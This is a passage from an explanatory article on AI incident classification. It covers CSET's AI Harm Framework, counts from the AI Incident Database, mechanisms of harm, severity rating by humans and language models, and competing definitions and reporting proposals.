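| Human health and social work | 15 | 7 | 47% |
| **Basis of differential treatment** | | | |
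| Race | 43 | 37 | 86% |
| Sex | 21 | 18 | 86% |
| Sexual orientation or gender identity | 11 | 7 | 64% |

The definition changes how the sectors compare. Among all annotated incidents, education and law enforcement have about the same number, 15 and 16. Among those that meet the definition, law enforcement has more than twice as many as education. Entertainment also drops from above transportation to slightly below it. A policymaker could therefore set different priorities depending on which counts they used, although the numbers are so small that reclassifying a few incidents would affect the comparison.

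Excluded incidents were not necessarily harmless. An incident can fail the definition because there was no harm, no AI, no direct link between them or no suitable victim, and the charts do not separate these reasons. The kidney formula is probably one of the six excluded race cases, and it failed only because it is not AI. Not every incident that passes involves harm that occurred, because the definition includes harm issues.

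Incidents with a recorded basis for differential treatment were more likely to meet the definition than incidents in general. Across all categories combined, about 83 per cent of the entries for a basis remain after filtering, compared with 65 per cent of the entries for a sector. An annotator who can name a basis such as race has usually already found a possible harm and a describable group, so the incident has fewer remaining requirements to fail. The difference is therefore not evidence that AI is more often to blame for discrimination than for other harms.

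### How many incidents CSET annotated

Published totals for the annotated incidents differ. Paeth and colleagues counted 214 in 2024, which is consistent with Hoffmann's "more than 200" in 2025. CSET says in its GitHub repository that it applied the taxonomy to "nearly 300" incidents and has since discontinued the work.

Later annotation is unlikely to explain the difference, because Paeth and colleagues were consulting AIID in August 2024, two months after the work ended. Most likely, "nearly 300" includes incidents that annotators started but never finished or published, so 214 is the safer number to use. The record for Uber's red lights, for example, displays nothing under CSETv1 except the incident number. The charts also fit 214 better. They contain 268 sector entries, and nearly 300 complete records should have produced more, because one incident can have several.

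AIID held just over 750 incidents when Paeth and colleagues counted, so CSET had covered a little more than a quarter of them. The database has more than doubled since then, and CSETv1 includes none of the new incidents.

### What the sample leaves out

Even a complete set of annotations would not be a random sample of AI harm, because AIID relies mostly on news stories. Hoffmann and Frase found that more than 99 per cent of AIID's reports were in English in March 2023. They expect the database to miss incidents outside the English-speaking world and to overrepresent newsworthy ones. It probably also underrepresents problems that developers caught before release, since companies rarely publish those.

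Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, explain why raw counts are a poor guide to danger even when every record is accurate. A count depends on how much people use a system, how often each use causes harm, and how much of that harm gets reported. Roughly:

recorded harms = uses × harms per use × share of harms reported

Suppose delivery robots make a million trips in a year and injure someone once every 10,000 trips, and newspapers report 5 per cent of the injuries. There are 100 injuries, and five enter the database. The next year the robots make two million trips and are twice as safe per trip, but newspapers have become interested and report 20 per cent of the injuries. There are still 100 injuries, but 20 enter the database. Someone who looked only at the database would think the problem had become four times worse.

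The records also differ greatly in how many instances of harm each one covers. Mengesha and colleagues, who include AIID's founder, used a language model to search AIID for cases in which chatbots encouraged suicide or self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found two incidents in 2024, each about one person's suicide, and 12 in 2025, which they estimated covered between 10,014 and 110,025 instances of harm. Six of the 12 were about individuals, three were about safety tests, and three were composite accounts, including one based on a statement by OpenAI about its users.

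## How others have used and extended the framework

The CSET AI Harm Framework requires a direct link between an AI system and a harm, but it does not specify how the system contributes. In October 2025, Hoffmann studied this by re-examining the incidents CSET had annotated, looking at the "chain of harm", the series of events between an AI system's deployment and the harm. Hoffmann found six recurring patterns and calls them mechanisms.

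### Six mechanisms of harm

| Mechanism | How the harm comes about | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Harm by design (intentional) | The developer builds the system to do harm | Online marketplaces allegedly rigged their search results to favour their own brands |
| Misuse (intentional) | A user does harm with the system against the developer's intentions | Users of the forum 4chan made hateful imitations of celebrities' voices |
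| Attack (intentional) | An attacker makes the system misbehave | Experiments showed that attackers could make a Tesla veer into the oncoming lane |
| AI failure (unintentional) | The system makes errors, malfunctions or gives biased results | An Arkansas algorithm miscalculated home-care hours for more than 19 per cent of the people in a programme |
| Failure of human oversight (unintentional) | The people supervising the system do not correct it | Reviewers accepted software's implausible accusations of cheating |
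| Integration harm (unintentional) | A system that works as intended does harm in the setting where it is used | Amazon's search ranked products with vaccine misinformation above accurate ones |

Recording the mechanism of a harm as well as its category can show that people had a chance to prevent it. In the cheating case, a testing company used voice recognition to catch people who had sent someone else to take their English test for a UK visa. The software flagged 97 per cent of recordings over three years. Two members of staff had to agree before the company declared a result invalid, and they did so for more than half of the flagged tests. The government then cancelled visas and began deportations. A record of the harm alone would show that people lost their visas, but not that staff had reviewed the flagged tests.

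CSET had not chosen its annotated incidents at random, and the AI Incident Database (AIID) had grown by more than half since 2023. Hoffmann therefore also classified 200 incidents drawn at random from the database. AI failures contributed to 89 of them, more than any other mechanism. Given the sample size, the share across the whole AIID at the time was probably between 38 and 51 per cent.

In 48 of the 200 incidents, Hoffmann could not tell misuse from harm by design. News reports rarely reveal which model produced a deepfake, so an outsider can't know whether someone abused an ordinary image generator or used an app built to make deepfakes. The difference matters for policy because developers' safeguards can reduce misuse but don't help when the developer intends the harm.

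Hoffmann also found that most incidents were unintentional. This result depends partly on Hoffmann's decision to count borderline cases, such as a company ignoring a foreseeable harm, as unintentional unless there was evidence otherwise. Hoffmann mentions no second annotator, so it is hard to know how often someone else would have decided differently.

Hoffmann concludes that no single kind of safeguard will be enough. Better security helps against attacks and misuse, for example, but does nothing about integration harms such as those from Starbucks's scheduling algorithm. Hoffmann also argues that policymakers pay too much attention to the most powerful models, because many incidents involved simpler systems built for one task.

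The incidents are good evidence that simple systems can do serious harm, but weaker evidence for the report's broader claim that the risk of harm "correlates only weakly with model capabilities", because nobody knows how often people used each kind of system. In a summary of the findings, Hoffmann accepts that the pattern may change as general-purpose models spread, and recommends that policymakers set up an incident reporting regime, partly to overcome the limits of the data.

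### Rating severity

Counting mechanisms does not measure how bad each incident was. CSET's first taxonomy, from 2021, had a severity scale with five levels from "negligible" to "critical". The AI Incident Database lists 46 incidents as negligible, 19 as minor, 12 as moderate, 6 as severe and 16 as unclear. The scale mixed harm with near harm and used the same levels for different kinds of harm. "Moderate" could mean that someone was injured or that an incident "materially affected" someone's finances.

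Hoffmann and Frase postponed severity and spread in 2023. The MIT AI Incident Tracker, which classifies AIID's incidents automatically, has since done much of the work on severity. Mylius (2025), in *Scalable AI Incident Classification*, describes how the tool used a large language model, Claude Sonnet, in two steps:

1. The model read the reports of an incident, summarised them and listed the harms by category. It also classified the type of risk and its cause.
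2. In a separate request, the model rated the severity of the harm in each category. This time it received only structured information about the harms, because commentary in the original reports had contributed to mistakes.

The tool stored a short justification for every decision, so that people could trace errors.

Mylius's scale has ten categories based on CSET's work. They follow the general list in the 2023 paper more closely than CSET's shorter version for AIID, but split damage to property, infrastructure and the environment into three categories. Each category has its own levels, and Mylius does not claim that a given level of financial loss is as bad as the same level of physical harm.

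Spot-checks suggested that about 20 per cent of incidents had a severity rating one or two points away from a human's, and some ratings were much further off. Each incident had up to ten ratings, so the share of individual ratings that differed could be much lower. Disagreement was more common in categories that depend on interpretation, as it had been for CSET's human annotators.

The tracker now has 13 categories. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Taxonomy*, the additions are psychological harm, epistemic harm (roughly, damage to people's knowledge and beliefs), and child sexual exploitation and abuse. Psychological harm was one of the gaps that Hoffmann and Frase left for users to fill. The five levels run from "negligible" to "catastrophic", but "negligible" also includes incidents with no reported harm of that type. A count of negligible physical harms would therefore include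 both scraped knees and incidents in which nobody was hurt.

### How well people agree about severity

The ratings need to be checked against human ratings, but people do not agree very well with each other. For the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research independently rated ten incidents in the original ten categories. Their agreement was 0.31 on severity, conventionally called "fair", and 0.56 on the level of risk under the EU's AI Act, or "moderate".

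These figures are quadratic weighted kappas, which correct for chance agreement as Cohen's kappa does but penalise large disagreements more than small ones. A disagreement of three levels counts nine times as much as a disagreement of one level. The reviewers could have agreed on most ratings and still scored 0.31. If most incidents had no harm in most categories, a few disagreements about the remaining ratings could lower the score sharply.

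The team then compared eight language models' ratings with the labels the reviewers had settled on after discussion. On severity, several models agreed with these labels at least as well as the reviewers had agreed with each other. This comparison probably favours the models, because discussion should remove some of the reviewers' individual mistakes. A model exactly as reliable as one reviewer could therefore agree better with the final labels than the two reviewers had agreed with each other. Comparing the models with each reviewer's original ratings would be fairer.

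The models did much worse on the EU's risk levels, where four of the eight agreed with the reviewers less than chance would predict. After the team clarified the instructions, one model, Claude Opus 4.6, matched or exceeded the human benchmark on all five classifications. However, the team had improved the instructions using the same ten incidents it tested the models on, and it plans to set some incidents aside for future checks. The pilot also provides no evidence about the three newer categories.

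### Using the scale for forecasts and priorities

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) drew the severity levels for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* from CSET's framework and Mylius's scale. They surveyed 272 AI experts about 24 kinds of risk using the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing other people's reasoning.

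For 18 of the 24 risks, experts saw at least a 10 per cent chance of catastrophic harm by late 2030 if organisations and governments continued their existing practices. "Catastrophic" could mean more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial loss. The financial threshold is much easier to reach, since a single hurricane can cause $100 billion of damage. An expert thinking about money might therefore give a much higher probability than one thinking about deaths. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts may have focused on one kind of harm and that the thresholds may not be equivalent.

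Hoffmann and Frase allow an AI system to be the harmed entity, but none of the ten areas of harm in the study's adapted version covered AI systems. For questions about AI welfare, the researchers told experts to adapt the survey's column for human and civil rights. Many experts found this difficult, and the researchers left these results out of the main charts.

Giudici, Sarabia and Vei (2026), in *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids*, used the tracker's ratings of 1,498 incidents to ask which harms deserve priority. Each incident had separate ratings for direct, indirect and inferred harm in ten categories. One of their measures is higher when more of a category's ratings are severe. Another adapts the Gini index, which economists use for income inequality, to measure how unevenly the incidents are spread across the five severity levels.

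| Category | Severity score, direct harm | Concentration index |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious content | 0.3588 (highest) | 0.3592 (lowest) |
| Environmental harm | 0.2499 (lowest) | 0.4612 (highest) |

The two measures rank these categories at opposite ends because the concentration index does not depend on whether incidents cluster at severe or mild ratings. If every incident had the lowest rating, the paper's formula would give an index of about 0.462. Environmental harm has almost exactly that index, so it ranks first mainly because AIID contains hardly any incidents where such harm was serious.

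Giudici and colleagues suggest that categories with high concentration may warrant closer examination, but warn that a high value does not mean greater severity. Policymakers should not set priorities by this index alone, because doing so would shift attention towards harms that the database barely records.

### Definitions that still differ

A shared severity scale can make incidents easier to compare only if people also agree on which events to count. The main schemes still use different terms and thresholds.

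| Scheme | Harm occurred | Harm nearly occurred | Harm could occur |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSET AI Harm Taxonomy | Harm event | Near-miss | Harm issue |
| AI Incident Database | Incident | Incident | Issue |
| OECD | Incident | Hazard | Hazard |
| EU AI Act | Serious incident, for certain harms | Not covered | Not covered |
| AIAAIC harm taxonomy | Actual harm | Potential harm | Potential harm |

Researchers can easily compare CSET's records with the OECD's by combining CSET's near-misses and harm issues. Sorting the OECD's hazards into those two categories is harder, because the label "hazard" does not show how close the harm came to happening.

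The EU's definition is much narrower. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) quote the AI Act's list of serious incidents in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*. The list covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of legal duties that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. CSET counts scraped skin as an injury, so an analyst would need a severity rating to work out which of CSET's injuries might qualify. The Act sets deadlines of between two and 15 days for reporting serious incidents, so disagreements about its definition matter more than disagreements about a research label.

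*A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* presents AIAAIC's taxonomy, which divides harm into nine types and 69 more specific harms. Annotators mark each harm as actual or potential, so they could record an actual financial loss and a potential injury in the same incident. CSET's annotators make this distinction only for tangible harm, and they assign one level to the whole incident. AIAAIC's taxonomy also has separate types for psychological harm, reputational harm and loss of autonomy, which CSET's framework lacks.

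In 2023, Hoffmann and Frase compared AIAAIC's collection with AIID to show why a common structure was necessary. A year later, AIAAIC's paper still described the two collections' outputs as inconsistent because their taxonomies and definitions differed.

### CSET's proposals for incident reporting

CSET itself has moved towards common definitions for governments. In 2024, it recommended a US system that would combine mandatory reports from organisations, voluntary reports, and reports from the public and journalists. It also called for a standardised classification system and an independent agency to investigate significant incidents. It argued that healthcare's reliance on voluntary reporting had left incidents unrecorded and produced data that analysts could not compare.

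CSET followed this in January 2025 with a list of what a mandatory report should contain, including the type of event, the harm and its severity, technical data, the people affected and the circumstances. For the full proposal, *AI Incidents*, Dixon and Frase (2025) reviewed CSET's framework and 11 other databases and documents. They considered the framework's division into tangible and intangible harm flexible, but chose the OECD's more descriptive categories because these would make it easier to analyse many reports together. The OECD's list has seven categories, including reputational and psychological harm.

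This is a significant change from the 2023 approach, which let each user choose its own definitions as long as it documented them. Frase co-wrote both papers. In recommending what governments should collect, CSET started from common definitions, though Dixon and Frase also let regulators adapt the list to their own sectors. The two approaches can coexist, since a research group may need freedom that would be unworkable when reporting is required by law.

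The proposal separates near misses from hazards, as CSET's taxonomy separates near-misses from other harm issues. Organisations would have to report near misses but not hazards, because too many reports could overwhelm the system. But the two CSET papers seem to put the boundary in different places. Dixon and Frase's example of a near miss is a self-driving car that fails to stop at a stop sign when no other cars are at the junction. In the 2023 paper, a car that runs a red light with nobody nearby is a harm issue but not a near-miss. A company using the 2023 definition could therefore leave out events that the newer proposal would require it to report.

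Dixon and Frase list seven severity factors, including how long the harm lasted, whether it can be put right and how many people were exposed. The number of people exposed would provide some of the information about spread that the framework lacks. But they leave the severity rating for later work, as Hoffmann and Frase did.

### Coverage of the database

Sidhu and colleagues report that nobody has applied any of AIID's taxonomies to the full database. This is clearly true of CSET's taxonomy, which covers 214 incidents, but less clear for automated classification. Mylius wrote in 2025 that the automated tool had processed the full AIID dataset, and the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* gives a total of 1,600 classified incidents, slightly below AIID's highest incident number.

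These claims may refer to different things, since Sidhu and colleagues discuss the taxonomies on AIID's own site, while the tracker publishes its severity ratings separately. The database also keeps growing, so a classification that covered every incident one month can be incomplete the next. This suggests that the tracker has covered most of AIID, while human annotators have applied CSET's taxonomy to only a small part of it.

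The tracker's coverage also does not mean that someone has checked every incident against CSET's definition of AI harm. Neither of the two steps Mylius describes includes CSET's full test of whether there was an AI system and a direct link. In the data that Giudici and colleagues used, the Boeing 737 Max incident has a direct physical harm rating of 4 out of 5, even though CSET's annotators had been unsure whether the aircraft's software was AI.

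A language model could make two organisations' records comparable by rereading the original reports from both and classifying them in the same way, instead of converting one organisation's records into the other's categories. Mylius gives this as one reason for building the tool. The model could recover details that an organisation had left out of its records, such as minor injuries, if they were in the reports, but it could not find incidents that neither organisation had collected. Any consistent error by the model would also affect both sets of records.

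Sidhu and colleagues argue that having several taxonomies can be useful because analysts can use them to answer different questions. The visa case, for example, needs one label for the harm to the people accused and another for the failure of oversight. They argue that legal definitions are different because companies need to know what they must report. This is a good argument for combining a taxonomy of harms with a taxonomy of causes. It is less persuasive for combining two taxonomies of harms, since analysts would still have to reconcile different answers to the same question.

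### Citation and adoption

Many researchers cite the CSET AI Harm Framework without using it to classify anything. Golpayegani, Pandit and colleagues (2026) review it in *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance*, but base their own machine-readable vocabulary on the AI Act and international standards. They call CSET's annotation schema detailed but "not formal". Formal, machine-readable definitions make it easier for software to exchange and compare records. AIAAIC's paper likewise compares the framework's categories with AIAAIC's own.

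The MIT tracker's use of CSET's harm categories is the clearest adoption of the framework outside CSET. The Delphi study took its severity levels partly from Mylius's scale, and the study of harm concentration used the tracker's data, so neither adoption is fully independent. All three use CSET's list of harms much more than its test for deciding whether an event is an AI harm.
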